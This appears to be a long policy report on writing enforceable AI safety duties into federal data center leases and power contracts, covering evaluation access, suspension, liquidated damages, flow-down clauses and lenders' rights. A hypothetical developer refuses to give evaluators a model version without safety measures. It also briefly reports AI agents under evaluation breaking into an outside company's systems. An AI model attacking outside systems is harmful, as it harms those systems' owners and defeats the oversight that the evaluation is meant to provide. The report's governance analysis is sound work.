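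In June, Invenergy gave up four more offshore wind leases in a deal worth $765 million (DiGangi, 2026, *Trump administration buys out 4 more offshore wind leases for $765M*). By early July, the agreements had ended nine planned wind farms at a cost of $2.7 billion (Patteson, 2026, *Trump administration spending nearly $3 billion to kill offshore wind projects*).

Interior said "protracted litigation" would benefit neither side, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Agrees to Deal to Cancel Two More Offshore Wind Farm Leases* (2026). The companies had reason to agree, since they had not started building and the government could withhold the approvals they needed. Ocean Winds, which co-owns Bluepoint and Golden State, had already described its American investments as stranded. The operator of a finished data center with a paying tenant would probably demand far more than a refund.

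The buyouts may not be final either. Several states have challenged the TotalEnergies deal in court, and critics question whether the government had the right to buy back the leases and where the money will come from, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration to Buy Back Four More Offshore Wind Leases*.

Buying back leases also has an older precedent. The Obama administration withdrew Utah oil leases that its predecessor had auctioned in 2008, and it refunded the bids, according to Rigzone's *Trump Cancels More Wind Leases*.

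Another recent dispute concerns a right of way that an earlier administration granted to a group from Nuiqsut, an Inupiat village in northern Alaska. The right of way gave residents some control over oil development on about a million acres of caribou habitat. The Interior Department cancelled it in December 2025, shortly before a planned sale of oil leases in the area.

The group sued in January and in March won a temporary order restoring the agreement. KNBA's *Judge reinstates conservation agreement in Alaska's National Petroleum Reserve* (2026) reports that Judge Gleason treated the apparent violation of a property right as irreparable harm in itself, so the group did not have to show that oil leasing would cause such harm.

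Judge Gleason of the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska restored the right of way in *Nuiqsut Trilateral, Inc. v. Burgum et al* (2026), dated November 24. She found that Interior had misread the petroleum reserve law by treating conservation as "secondary and subordinate" to oil leasing, according to *Alaska Judge Restores 1M-Acre Caribou Habitat Protections* (Owens, 2026). The ruling is encouraging for people who want signed restrictions to outlast an administration. But Nuiqsut's residents held the right themselves and wanted to defend it, while a data center lessee would usually be glad to lose a safety duty.

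### How long enforcement takes

What happens on the site during a dispute matters more than how long the dispute lasts. The table gives both for the main contested cases.

| Case | Time taken | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Teapot Dome | About three and a half years from lawsuit to final ruling | Receivers looked after the field |
| Arctic Refuge | About 18 months from cancellation to the ruling against it; appeal unresolved | AIDEA could not explore |
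| Twin Metals | More than four years, with an appeal pending in April 2026 | The company could not mine the federal land |
| Solenex | Seven years from cancellation to settlement | Nobody drilled |
| Revolution Wind, first order | One month from the order to the injunction | Construction stopped, then resumed |
| Five wind projects | Up to about six weeks from the order to the injunctions | Construction stopped, then resumed |
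| Nuiqsut right of way | Three months to a temporary order, 11 months to a ruling | The protection lapsed, then returned |

Delay helped the government when the lessee had not built anything. Interior lost the Arctic Refuge case in the district court, but by then it had kept AIDEA from exploring for nearly four years. The wind developers had ships, workers and half-built turbines at sea, and judges acted within weeks to let them continue. A data center would be in a similar position to the wind farms once construction was well under way, so a safety duty is likely to be easiest to enforce through cancellation before then.

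Suppose a lease requires outside tests of every new frontier model and gives the lessee 30 days to correct a breach. On March 1, 2030, DOE sends a notice that the lessee's tenant has refused a test. The lessee does nothing, so DOE terminates the lease on March 31, and the lessee sues the next day.

If the court moves as quickly as it did for Revolution Wind, it could decide in early May whether the data center may keep running during the case. If the rest of the lawsuit takes as long as AIDEA's, the ruling would come around September 2031, and an appeal could add another year or more. If the data center is allowed to keep running, the developer could finish training the untested model and release it long before the ruling.

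The wind example may be too pessimistic, because the developers had not broken their leases. A judge would probably be less willing to protect a lessee that had plainly refused a test it had agreed to. But a lessee with a good lawyer would argue that the test went beyond the lease, or that its tenant had offered a reasonable alternative. A judge might keep the data center open while deciding the case, because closing it would do expensive damage that a later ruling could not easily reverse.

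### What a suspension can and cannot do

A suspension stops activity without ending the lease, so an agency can suspend a lease while it investigates. It can also do so quickly. Interior suspended AIDEA's leases by letter on the day the Secretary ordered the review.

Judge Gleason upheld that suspension in August 2023, stressing its "temporary duration and limited scope." She found that Interior could pause the leases to fix legal errors that might lead a court to reject the whole program. She also found that Congress had given Interior the power to suspend them by adopting the petroleum reserve's rules. The laws used for data center leases do not appear to grant a comparable power, so DOE or the Army would probably need to include one in the lease.

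Courts have been less willing to uphold broad or open-ended halts. In December 2025, a federal judge struck down Trump's order blocking new wind projects, and the administration withdrew its appeal the following June. The Maritime Executive reports that the court objected to an indefinite suspension. Still, a temporary suspension can last a long time. AIDEA's leases had been suspended for more than two years when Gleason upheld the pause.

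To lift a suspension, a lessee can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the case is decided. The lessee generally has to show that it is likely to win and that, without the order, it would suffer harm that money could not repair later. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. In the wind cases, the government's main weakness was its evidence of urgency. It cited risks such as radar interference but had earlier approved the projects.

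An agency that suspended a data center over a dangerous model would need more specific evidence. A test result showing that a particular model could help an amateur make a nerve agent would be much stronger than a general concern about AI and national security. The agency could also order less than a full shutdown, such as a halt to one training run while other customers kept using the site. A judge would find it harder to call that order too broad.

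The government can also first ask a court for an order against the lessee, as it did at Teapot Dome. This would be slower than sending a letter, but a company that ignored the order could face penalties for contempt, and the court would have examined the government's evidence before anyone shut down the machines.

Even if a court upholds a suspension, it controls only what happens at the site. It could stop a training run that needed most of the computers there, at least until the developer found enough capacity elsewhere. It would do much less to stop the use of a finished model, because the developer could copy the weights to another data center within hours and run it there. To prevent that, DOE would need the developer to be bound by a duty that applied wherever it ran the model.

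## How could a safety duty be written so that a breach has consequences?

A safety duty is enforceable if an outsider can check whether the lessee has complied and the lease states what the agency may do if the lessee has not. The duty must also apply to the frontier developer, which usually has no contract with the government. Good drafting can remove many of the arguments a lessee would use to delay enforcement, but it cannot make an unwilling agency act.

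### Duties a court can measure

Suppose a lease requires a developer to "collaborate" on evaluations, much as the memorandum in Biden's order would have done. The developer gives government testers two days with a version of its model that has all its safety filters on, and then releases the model. The testers had wanted three weeks and a version without filters, to see what the model can do when someone gets around them. The developer could claim to have collaborated because it met the testers, answered their questions and provided a model, and a judge would have little basis for deciding whether two days was enough.

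A duty to report a security incident within 72 hours is much easier to judge, because the court only has to compare two times. If the lease requires the developer to admit named inspectors within a day of a request, the court can check the visitor log. Checking whether a company protects its model weights to a published security standard takes more work, but a trained assessor can go through the requirements one by one.

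The Department of Energy's list of possible clauses for Oak Ridge includes both duties that are open to dispute and duties that are easy to check. One clause would oblige the lessee to "cooperate with DOE to make reasonable modifications" to its activities when DOE changes its own facilities. The two sides could argue for months about what is reasonable. Another would require advance notice of nine kinds of event, including any change to the lessee's board of directors. Checking whether the lessee gave notice before the board changed would not require an expert.

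A clause on archaeology is a closer model for a safety duty. If the lessee discovers a grave or an artifact, it must tell DOE as soon as possible and protect the area from further disturbance until DOE tells it to proceed. A lease could require a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model during training to report it and pause. But the developer and DOE might disagree about whether a model's chemistry answers were dangerous, so the lease would have to specify a test and a score that triggers the pause.

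The Army's November 2026 offer includes a measurable duty to provide backup power. The lessee must supply the base within one hour of a grid outage, for at least 14 days, and prove that it can through tests at least once a year. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) adds that the lease will include named cybersecurity requirements, among them the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the military's program for checking how contractors protect sensitive government information. The certification requirement is a useful precedent for putting a named standard in a data center lease, although the program was not designed to protect model weights.

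Precise duties can also leave gaps. A developer can meet a 72-hour deadline with a report that tells the agency almost nothing, or pass every agreed test with a model that is dangerous in a way nobody thought to test. A vague duty covers more situations on paper, so an agency could keep a general duty to cooperate and attach the serious remedies only to specific duties. Agencies would also benefit from having a common starting point for each site. RAND recommends formal guidelines for data center partnerships that would cover security responsibilities and how the parties share risk.

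### One weak duty, redrafted

An agency might put a weak duty like this in a lease: "The lessee shall collaborate with the government on evaluations of frontier models developed at the site." The table shows one way to redraft it, using example numbers.

| Element | Redrafted term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer plans to release a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, any of them at the site. It gives 45 days' notice. |
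| Required access | Within 10 days of the notice, the evaluator named in the lease receives the model, including a version without safety measures, for 20 days. |
| Hold | The developer does not release the model anywhere until the evaluator confirms that it has had this access. |
| Evidence | An access log, a written statement from the evaluator and a certificate signed by an officer of the developer. |
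| Decision-maker | The agency's contracting officer declares a breach. An independent expert settles technical disputes within five days, and both sides follow the decision unless a court overturns it. |
| Cure period | Ten days to provide the access. There is no cure period if the developer has already released the model. |
| Remedy | Daily damages and suspension of the developer's training at the site, then termination if the breach continues for 90 days. |

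The trigger covers models trained even partly at the site. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the duty by finishing the last day of training elsewhere. The hold is needed because testing a model after release is too late.

Under this term the evaluator confirms only that it had access, not that the model is safe. An agency could impose a stronger duty by forbidding the release of any model that scored above a set level on a test of, for example, bioweapons knowledge. But the developer would have more reason to fight that duty, and the parties would have to agree on a score years before anyone built the model. The lease would also need to name a backup evaluator in case the government closed the first one or changed its role.

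The signed certificate adds some risk for the developer independent of the lease. Doran and colleagues warn that companies that give the government incomplete or inaccurate information under federal agreements may be excluded from federal contracts or face liability under the False Claims Act, a federal anti-fraud law. It is uncertain whether that law would cover a false certificate about a model test when no payment depended on it. Exclusion from federal contracts could still matter to a developer that sells to the government.

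### A refusal, day by day

In a hypothetical case, a company called Millbrook leases land from DOE and sublets a finished data center to Quillon, a frontier developer. The lease contains the redrafted term, and Millbrook has copied it into the sublease.

- Day 0: Quillon gives notice that it will release a new model on day 45.
- Day 10: The evaluator's access is due. Quillon provides only the version that its customers will use. It says that no version without safety measures exists, because it trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests.
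- Day 11: The evaluator sends DOE the access log and a statement of what is missing.
- Day 12: DOE's contracting officer sends Millbrook a notice of breach, with copies to Quillon and Millbrook's bank. The 10-day cure period begins.
- Day 14: Millbrook demands the access under the sublease. Quillon still refuses, so Millbrook asks the independent expert to decide.
- Day 19: The expert finds that Quillon saved a copy of the model before the safety training and that the lease requires it to provide this copy.
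- Day 22: The cure period ends.
- Day 23: Daily damages begin. DOE orders Millbrook to suspend Quillon's training at the site but leaves other customers alone.
- Day 24: Quillon asks a court to lift the suspension.
- Day 29: Quillon provides the saved copy and drops its lawsuit. DOE lifts the suspension. Millbrook owes six days of damages, which it recovers from Quillon under the sublease.
- Day 49: The evaluator finishes, and Quillon releases the model four days late.

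If the case had continued, the judge would have had an access log and an expert's written reasons. Under the weak version, Quillon could have argued that the word "collaborate" never entitled anyone to the saved copy, and the judge might have let training continue until a trial. The redrafted term does not guarantee that the judge would uphold the suspension, but DOE could more easily show that it was likely to win.

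The suspension would not have stopped Quillon from releasing the finished model from another data center on day 30. Millbrook could have sued to enforce the hold in the sublease, but few landlords want to sue a tenant that provides most of their rental income. If Quillon had signed a direct agreement with DOE, DOE could have asked a court to forbid the release, on the grounds that money could not undo a release.

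The redrafted term would probably not have covered the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem was the agents' conduct during an evaluation rather than a developer's refusal of one. An incident-reporting duty could have covered it if the duty defined incidents to include a model's attacks on outside systems and applied wherever the developer ran the agents. The lease would also have to specify when the reporting period starts. A developer may not know what its agents have done until the victim notices, so a period that starts only when the developer finds out would reward poor monitoring.

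### From inspection to removal

An agency needs several remedies of varying severity. If termination is the only one, the agency must respond to a late report by either taking back the data center or doing nothing.

#### Inspection and corrective plans

Inspection is the mildest remedy because it places little burden on the lessee, and it often settles whether there has been a breach. Because a right to enter the property may not cover the models, the lease would need to list the records that inspectors may see, such as training logs and security alerts, and let them question staff. It would also need to protect trade secrets, or the developer would have a legitimate reason to refuse inspection.

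If inspectors find a problem, the agency can require a corrective plan with a deadline for each step. The lease should make failure to carry out the plan a separate breach. Otherwise, if the lessee ignored the plan, the agency would have to prove the original problem again.

#### Liquidated damages

Liquidated damages are a sum the parties agree in advance for a particular breach, so that nobody has to prove the actual loss later. They seem well suited to AI safety because the loss from a missed evaluation is very hard to calculate, but courts will not enforce a sum meant to punish. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Liquidated Damages Provisions*, an archived guide for government lawyers, takes its test for these clauses from *Priebe & Sons v. United States*, a 1947 U.S. Supreme Court case.

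Priebe agreed to sell dried eggs to the government for shipment to England and Russia during the Second World War. The contract required the company to have the eggs inspected and ready by May 18, 1942, and the government could then call for them at any time in the next 10 days. The inspection was not finished until May 22. The government did not ask for any eggs until May 26, and Priebe delivered them on time. The government still deducted 10 cents a pound because the inspection had been late.

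The Court refused to enforce the deduction. It accepted that liquidated damages are useful when a loss is hard to measure, and that they can be valid even if the actual loss is smaller. But the contract had a separate charge for late deliveries, so the deduction could apply only when the eggs arrived on time and the government had lost nothing. The government argued that the deduction encouraged sellers to prepare promptly. The Court treated this argument as an admission that the deduction was only "an added spur to performance."

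This is a problem for a safety duty because its main purpose is to influence the developer's behavior. The sum would be easier to defend if the agency based it on its own costs. In *Wise v. Stannard* (1919), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided and later cited with approval in the egg case, a builder owed $200 for each day that two government laboratories were late. The contract linked that sum to extra inspection, rents, salaries and other expenses.

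DOE could do the same with evaluations. If a delay leaves the evaluator's staff and reserved computers idle at a cost of $80,000 a day, Quillon's six-day delay would come to $480,000. DOE could easily defend that sum, but a company that rents a multibillion-dollar data center would have little trouble paying it. A charge of $10 million a day would give Quillon a stronger reason to avoid delays, but a court would probably ask what loss it represented.

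DOE would have difficulty justifying the charge by the harm a dangerous model could do, because most of that harm would fall on the public, and contract damages normally compensate the other party to the contract. DOE could include the government's own likely costs, such as responding to a cyberattack, but it would need a serious estimate made before the lease was signed. It should also charge less for filing a form late than for releasing a model, because the same large sum for every breach would look like punishment.

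The egg case also suggests that the lease should explain why each step matters. The Court said it might have seen the inspection date differently if the seller had been required to tell the government when the certificates were ready, because the government might then have used the notice to plan its shipping. A lease could similarly state that the evaluator books staff and computers based on the developer's notice, so a late notice costs money even if the test eventually takes place.

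Congress could solve much of the problem by authorizing penalties in data center leases. The Court found no such authority in the wartime law behind the egg contract and refused to infer it from the general power to buy goods on suitable terms. The general power to set lease terms probably would not authorize penalties either. Four justices dissented. Justice Black read the clause as an agreement to lower the price of eggs that were not ready on time. Justice Frankfurter would have called the charge a penalty in an ordinary contract, but he thought a wartime contract deserved different treatment.

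Without a new law, an agency could set a higher rent and discount it for each year the lessee met its safety duties. Justice Black used the same idea to defend the egg contract, but the majority did not accept it. A lessee that lost a large discount over a harmless breach could therefore argue that the loss was in effect a penalty. The discount would be easier to defend if the agency could show what the evaluations were worth to it.

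#### Performance bonds

With a performance bond, an insurer or similar company promises to pay if the lessee fails to do what it agreed to. A bank's letter of credit can serve the same purpose. Either one protects the agency when the lessee is a company created for one project, with few assets apart from the data center. If the bond allows payment on demand, the agency can also collect money before a lawsuit ends.

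The Army already requires lessees to provide a bond or letter of credit for removing the facility. According to Holland & Knight, an independent engineer calculates the amount, the lessee provides the bond or letter of credit before it disturbs the land, and the parties review the amount every five years. The Army does not reduce the amount for the resale value of the equipment. An agency could set up a safety bond in the same way, large enough to cover the cost of completing an evaluation or hiring a security team after a theft of model weights. But a bond would probably not avoid the limit on penalties. If Quillon would not owe $10 million for a late form, a court is unlikely to let DOE take $10 million from Quillon's insurer for it.

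DOE's terms for one of the two Oak Ridge areas seem to require the removal bond only about five years before the lease ends, but elsewhere the terms require payment or a bond before construction. If the later date applies, a lessee that breaches a safety duty in year 10 of a long lease might not yet have provided the bond.

#### Suspension, termination and removal

Suspension affects what the developer wants most from the site, which is computing time. The lease should let the agency suspend one developer or one training run, require it to give written reasons, and set a date when the suspension ends unless the agency renews it. Besides being easier to defend in court, a limited suspension is one the agency is more likely to use, because it would not have to shut down hospitals or businesses that rent other machines in the same building. (An agency with some control over electricity might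 cut off the power instead, but a power contract raises its own questions.)

The negotiators of each lease have to decide whether a safety breach is grounds for termination. A careful draft would list the breaches that justify it, such as releasing a model before a required test or concealing the theft of its weights. If the lease instead allowed termination for any "material breach," the lessee could argue that a missed evaluation was minor compared with the decades of rent it had promised to pay.

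After termination, the agency can require the lessee to remove the facility at the lessee's expense, as the Oak Ridge terms allow. At Idaho, the lessee would decommission and restore the site over a negotiated period after the lease ends, according to Holland & Knight (2025). At Oak Ridge, that period is 24 months after the lease ends for one area. For the other, the lessee must finish restoration at least 24 months before the lease ends or DOE terminates it, a deadline that would already have passed if DOE terminated the lease suddenly over a safety breach.

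Requiring removal adds little to the threat, because a lessee that follows every rule may also have to clear the site when its lease expires. A breach mostly brings that cost forward. Demolition would not make a model any safer, and DOE would usually gain more by keeping the building and leasing it to an operator that accepted the tests.

### How DOE enforces safety at its own sites

DOE has long enforced safety by contract, but with companies that it pays. Private contractors manage and operate most of its laboratories and nuclear weapons plants, and DOE pays their costs plus a fee. Its contracting rule *Solicitation provision and contract clauses* requires these contracts to include a clause that lets DOE reduce the fee when the contractor violates safety or security requirements.

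The current clause, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), sorts failures into three degrees. The third column shows what each would cost a contractor that had otherwise earned a $40 million fee.

| Degree of failure | Reduction of the fee | On a $40 million fee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 to 100 percent | $10.4 million to $40 million | A safety failure that could reasonably be expected to kill a worker |
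| Second | 11 to 26 percent | $4.4 million to $10.4 million | Breaking an approved safety plan |
| Third | Up to 11 percent | Up to $4.4 million | Not correcting a problem that inspectors have documented |

Several features of this clause would suit AI. DOE's contracting officer can set the reduction without the contractor's agreement, but must consider mitigating factors, such as whether the contractor found and reported the problem itself, which gives contractors a reason to look for their own mistakes. Failing to promptly report a loss of Top Secret nuclear information is a first-degree failure, as the loss itself can be. A lease could likewise treat concealing the theft of a model as seriously as the theft itself.

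DOE can also withhold part of a contractor's fee for a near miss, when the contractor breaks the rules and almost causes an accident. This goes further than the egg case would allow for liquidated damages, which are unenforceable if the breach could cause no loss. One explanation is that a contractor earns its fee partly by working safely, so DOE is declining to pay for safe work it did not receive.

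If financial remedies are too slow, DOE can stop the work. The standard safety clause in these contracts lets a contracting officer halt work that causes substantial harm or an imminent danger to workers, the public or the environment. The contractor gets no extra time or fee for the interruption.

DOE has long used fee reductions. An earlier version of the clause, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2009), already made payment depend on safety compliance. But the effect of these reductions depends on careful drafting. An older U.S. Government Accountability Office study of these fees found that DOE's Office of Science used a scoring system with undefined terms, which staff applied inconsistently. A contractor that fell short could have received up to 84 percent of its award fee, while DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration allowed no award fee for unsatisfactory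 work.

The comparison with a data center lease fails mainly because DOE pays its contractors, whereas a lessee pays rent to DOE. DOE can withhold a contractor's fee even if the contractor objects, but to impose a financial remedy on a lessee, it would have to collect extra money, perhaps through a lawsuit. A rent discount, a cash deposit or a bond payable on demand would narrow this difference, because DOE would then hold something the lessee wanted.

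An agency that bought computing capacity from its own tenant would have more to withhold if the tenant breached a safety duty. The Department of the Air Force does not currently plan to buy any, and it told bidders that any such purchase would be under an agreement separate from the lease. The lease would therefore still have to state whether a breach of one agreement counted as a breach of the other.

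DOE also relies on a large body of existing rules to decide how serious a failure is. The fee clause refers to safety laws, regulations and DOE directives, and inspectors have decades of experience with radiation and machinery. No equally mature set of rules exists for deciding whether a developer tested a model properly. An agency could copy the three degrees of failure into a lease, but it would have to write most of the definitions itself.

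### Flow-down clauses

Millbrook could act against Quillon only because it had copied the duty into the sublease. A flow-down clause requires the lessee to do this. DOE's possible clauses for Oak Ridge include one on kickbacks, which are secret payments for favorable treatment. The lessee must put the substance of that clause into all its subcontracts, including the requirement to pass it on. Subcontractors at every level must therefore pass the duty on to their own subcontractors.

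The anti-kickback clause defines a subcontract as one for obtaining supplies, materials, equipment or services, so it covers companies that sell to the lessee. A frontier developer buys from the lessee, so DOE would need to change the clause's scope as well as its subject to make it a safety clause. The new clause would need to cover every sublease and every agreement to provide computing capacity, at any level.

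The duty should also specify which customers it covers. A cloud company at the site might serve thousands of businesses that will never train a large model, and asking each of them to accept evaluations would be pointless. The duty could apply only to customers that use more than a set amount of computing power for training. The cloud company would then need to monitor usage and ask large customers what they are doing, because it may not know what runs on its machines.

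Each contract in the chain should repeat the safety duty and also give the provider the power to act on it, by letting it suspend, without owing damages, any customer that refuses an evaluation. Otherwise Millbrook might have to breach either its lease with DOE or its sublease with Quillon, and it would choose whichever was cheaper. Each contract should also state that the government may enforce the safety duty directly, because courts do not readily assume that an outsider can enforce somebody else's contract.

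The Army would have to add these terms early, because Holland & Knight report that it does not negotiate the substantive terms of the sample lease in its November offer. Bidders would have to accept a flow-down clause in the sample lease or not bid. If the sample omits the clause, an official at one base may have little opportunity to add it later.

### Leasehold mortgages and lenders' cure rights

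A bank that lends against a lease wants to keep the lease in force. It normally asks the landlord to send it a copy of any notice of breach and to give it extra time to fix the problem after the tenant's cure period ends. If the landlord still terminates the lease, the bank often has the right to a new one on the same terms, so it can bring in another operator.

These rights can help enforce a safety duty. On day 12, Millbrook's bank learns that a loan of several billion dollars may be at risk because Quillon will not hand over a copy of its model. The bank can put more pressure on Millbrook than DOE can, and it may have required Millbrook to agree to evict any subtenant that endangers the lease.

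However, the bank cannot cure every breach. It can pay overdue damages, but it cannot give the evaluator access to Quillon's model because it does not have the model. No one can cure the release of an untested model. Lenders often insist that a landlord may not terminate over a breach the lender cannot cure. If DOE agreed to this without exceptions, it would lose termination as a remedy for the most serious breaches. A better compromise would let the bank cure by removing the developer from the site within, say, 90 days, so that the developer would lose the computers but the bank would keep its security.

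The developer may have its own protection against termination. A large subtenant often asks for a non-disturbance agreement, in which the head landlord promises that the sublease will continue even if the main lease ends. If Quillon had one, DOE could terminate Millbrook's lease, but Quillon would stay in the building and pay rent to DOE or a new operator. Termination would then penalize Millbrook, which had tried to enforce the safety duty, rather than Quillon, which had refused to comply. DOE could prevent this by promising non-disturbance only while the subtenant meets its safety duties.

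Both agencies have kept some control over financing. At Oak Ridge, the lessee needs DOE's written approval before it pledges the lease or the project's cash flow as security, so DOE could refuse a loan agreement that weakened a safety remedy. The Army will generally reject any financing that restricts its right to terminate. The Army adopted this policy for reasons unrelated to AI models, but the policy would protect a safety duty just as well. However, banks may charge more or refuse to lend, particularly if the Army could terminate over a breach by a developer that the bank has never dealt with.

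## Could a power contract enforce safety duties?

The federal government can enforce a power contract only if it sells the electricity, buys it, or owns the land under the power plant. In most data center power deals, it does none of these. Cutting off electricity is still an attractive way to enforce a safety duty because it stops the computers without requiring anyone to evict a tenant. But the company that can cut the power is usually a utility, which earns money while the computers run and has no duty to supervise AI.

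### Who could cut the power at Paducah

Paducah is typical, except that the landlord is federal. NextEra's electricity is to reach Brookfield through two cooperatives, Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase, and nothing announced so far makes DOE a party to the power contracts. The Kentucky Public Service Commission must approve the agreement between the cooperatives because, according to POWER, it has authority over how they set rates and divide costs.

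If the parties wanted Brookfield's electricity to depend on safety tests of the models trained on the campus, they would naturally put that term in the retail contract. Jackson Purchase, a distribution cooperative with about 23,000 consumer-members in six counties, would then have the right to enforce it, but is unlikely to have anyone who can judge whether a developer gave an evaluator proper access to a model. DOE could use its lease to make Brookfield accept such a term, but it could not make Jackson Purchase offer one, because Jackson Purchase is not its tenant. The commission would probably ask what the term could cost the cooperatives' other members if the campus lost its power and stopped paying.

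### Why a utility would hesitate

If the campus drew its full 1.8 gigawatts around the clock at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, it would pay about $2.6 million a day. A utility that disconnected the campus over a refused model test would risk that income to enforce a duty owed to somebody else. The utility might still owe its own supplier for the power, and it might owe Brookfield damages if a court later found that the developer had complied.

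Utilities disconnect customers mostly for failing to pay or for endangering the network, both of which harm the utility. To make a utility act on a safety breach, the contract would have to remove most of the utility's risk in doing so. It could require the utility to suspend service when it receives a written order from a named federal agency, protect it from liability for obeying, and require the customer to keep paying minimum charges during the suspension. The utility would then not need to understand AI or decide who was right, but the agency would still have to choose to issue the order.

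On-site generation weakens the threat further. The 2 gigawatts of gas plants planned for Paducah could alone supply the whole campus, and the batteries could cover short gaps. Cutting the campus off from the public grid might therefore leave the computers running, depending on how the parties wire the site. To stop them, NextEra would have to shut down or disconnect plants that it is building specifically for this project. It would have even less reason to do so than an ordinary utility, which has other customers. If a data center company owned its plant outright, its gas supplier might be the only outsider able to cut its power.

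### What the federal power sellers' contracts allow

The government is in a stronger position when it sells the electricity itself. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, supplies most of Tennessee and parts of the neighboring states. The Bonneville Power Administration sells power in the Pacific Northwest, and the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA) sells power from federal dams across much of the West.

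#### The Western Area Power Administration

WAPA attaches standard provisions to its contracts, which WAPA's *Customer Notice (Oct. 18, 2024)* (2024) reproduces. They give it several remedies:

- If a customer does not pay a bill in full, WAPA can stop service on 15 days' written notice and refuse to resume it until the customer has paid.
- If a customer's equipment significantly interferes with the federal system and the customer will not fix it, WAPA can reduce or stop service.
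- If a customer's workers break the construction safety rules, WAPA can halt the work, and the customer cannot claim compensation.
- If a customer transfers its contract without permission, WAPA can end the contract, but only after a procedure that can take about seven months.

A customer that loses service over an unpaid bill or faulty equipment still owes its minimum charges. Applying the same rule to safety breaches would let the seller disconnect a customer at little cost, while the customer kept paying without receiving power. As written, none of these remedies covers a safety breach unrelated to the power system. WAPA would have to add one or rely on the ordinary legal remedies for breach of contract.

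The provisions contain duties unrelated to electricity. Customers may not discriminate in employment or, with some exceptions, use convict labor. A customer made up of smaller utilities must require its members to comply with both rules, so WAPA already uses a form of flow-down clause.

The employment provision incorporates part of Executive Order 11246 "the same as if the specific language had been written into the contract." The provision was still on WAPA's website in May 2025, after the order had been revoked. WAPA could argue that the incorporation wording keeps the duty in force. But the provision refers to the order "as amended or supplemented," so a customer could reply that revoking the order ended the duty too.

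WAPA's environmental provision is a better model because it makes facilities installed under the contract subject to "existing or subsequent applicable laws, regulations, and executive orders." The oil companies in the Mobil case won largely because their leases had no such broad reference to future law. Under another useful provision, waiving one default does not waive any later one, which would help an administration enforce a duty its predecessor had ignored.

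The main obstacle is that WAPA sells mostly to public bodies and cooperatives, which have a legal preference for its power, so a data center would normally buy from one of them. If WAPA cut off a town's utility because a developer there had refused a test, it would also cut supplies to the town's homes and hospitals. WAPA would do better to require the utility to include the safety duty and a right to disconnect in its contract with the data center.

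#### The Tennessee Valley Authority

TVA has the clearest authority to add conditions. Under the U.S. Code, its board may include in a power contract any terms it considers "necessary or desirable for carrying out the purposes of this chapter." The board may also reserve the right to cancel the contract if the buyer breaks those terms. These contracts can last up to 20 years.

It is uncertain whether AI safety serves "the purposes of this chapter." The TVA Act emphasizes cheap electricity for homes and farms and makes sales to industry a secondary purpose, so a duty to keep a data center from raising household bills would fit easily. TVA could defend a duty to protect model weights on national defense grounds, since national defense is also among the act's aims. A duty to test models for their ability to manipulate people, for example, would be harder to connect with anything in the act.

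TVA has used its contracts for purposes other than supplying electricity. Its *Power Contract* with Pennyrile, a rural cooperative in Kentucky, took effect in 1982 and forbids the cooperative to discriminate in employment. The contract cites federal policy as the reason and gives TVA's representatives access to the cooperative's records on recruitment and training. Unlike WAPA's provision, TVA's clause sets out the duty in full and does not depend on an executive order. A safety clause could use the same structure, with training logs in place of recruitment records.

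The Pennyrile contract also gives TVA two ways to reach a large electricity user. If the cooperative resells 5 megawatts or more of specially supplied power to a consumer, TVA may "reasonably require" special arrangements in both contracts. TVA may also serve the largest consumers directly, with a threshold of 10 million kilowatt-hours a month plus an allowance for the cooperative's household sales in the area. A data center drawing a steady gigawatt would use about 720 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month, so TVA could probably sell to it directly under a contract like this one and enforce a safety term without going through the cooperative. TVA introduced new long-term contracts in 2019, so the details may differ now.

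TVA would also have to respect the act's rule that cooperatives and cities may not discriminate between consumers of the same class. A safety duty that applied to one data center but not to a similar one might be challenged. TVA could reduce that risk by creating a separate class for data centers that train very large models.

#### Bonneville

The Bonneville Power Administration also attached the same standard general provisions to its contracts with utilities, its agreements on power for households, and its contracts with large industrial plants that bought from it directly (*Initial Northwest Power Act Power Sales Contracts*, 1992). The industrial contracts are the closest match for a data center, because the seller and the user of the power signed the same document. They are more than 30 years old, so they show only that Bonneville can sell power this way.

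Bonneville's founding statute gives its administrator wide discretion over contract terms, but because the agency's role is to sell power, that discretion might not extend to regulating a customer's software. The safest course for all three sellers would be a short act of Congress authorizing AI safety terms in their contracts.

### Buying the power or owning the land

As a buyer, the government can withhold payment. For example, TVA's purchasing terms include a clause on drug-free workplaces, which are no more closely related to electricity than AI is. If a supplier breaks the clause, TVA may suspend payments, terminate the contract or bar the supplier from government work, according to TVA's *Documents & Referenced Clauses*.

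This remedy would work against a data center company only if that company also sold power to the government. That could happen on an Air Force base, where one company might own both the data center and a power plant that supplies the base. But the base's electricity bill would be small compared with the income from a large data center, and the Air Force would be reluctant to get into a dispute with the company that supplied the base's backup power.

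Owning the land under the generator gives the government more control. At Piketon, the plans include 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation on DOE land for the data center, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. DOE could include a term in the power plant's lease that forbids the plant to supply any developer that has refused a required test. Unlike an ordinary utility, the plant's owner would then have a reason to suspend service, because continuing to supply the developer would put its lease at risk. This would matter most where part of the campus is private land, as at Piketon.

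### The Raker Act

Congress once attached a condition about electricity to a grant of federal land, and the government went to the Supreme Court to enforce it. The Raker Act of 1913 gave San Francisco land and rights of way in Yosemite National Park and a nearby national forest to build a water and power system at Hetch Hetchy. Section 6 barred the city from ever giving a private company the right to resell the water or electricity. If the city tried to transfer the rights it had received, the grant would "revert to the Government of the United States." Congress wanted the city to sell cheap power directly to its residents, in competition with Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E).

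The city accepted the conditions by ordinance and built the system. In 1925 it signed a contract to deliver the power to PG&E at a substation about 35 miles from San Francisco. PG&E sold the power along with its own, billed the customers, and made fixed monthly payments to the city. The city bought some of its own electricity back from PG&E as an ordinary customer.

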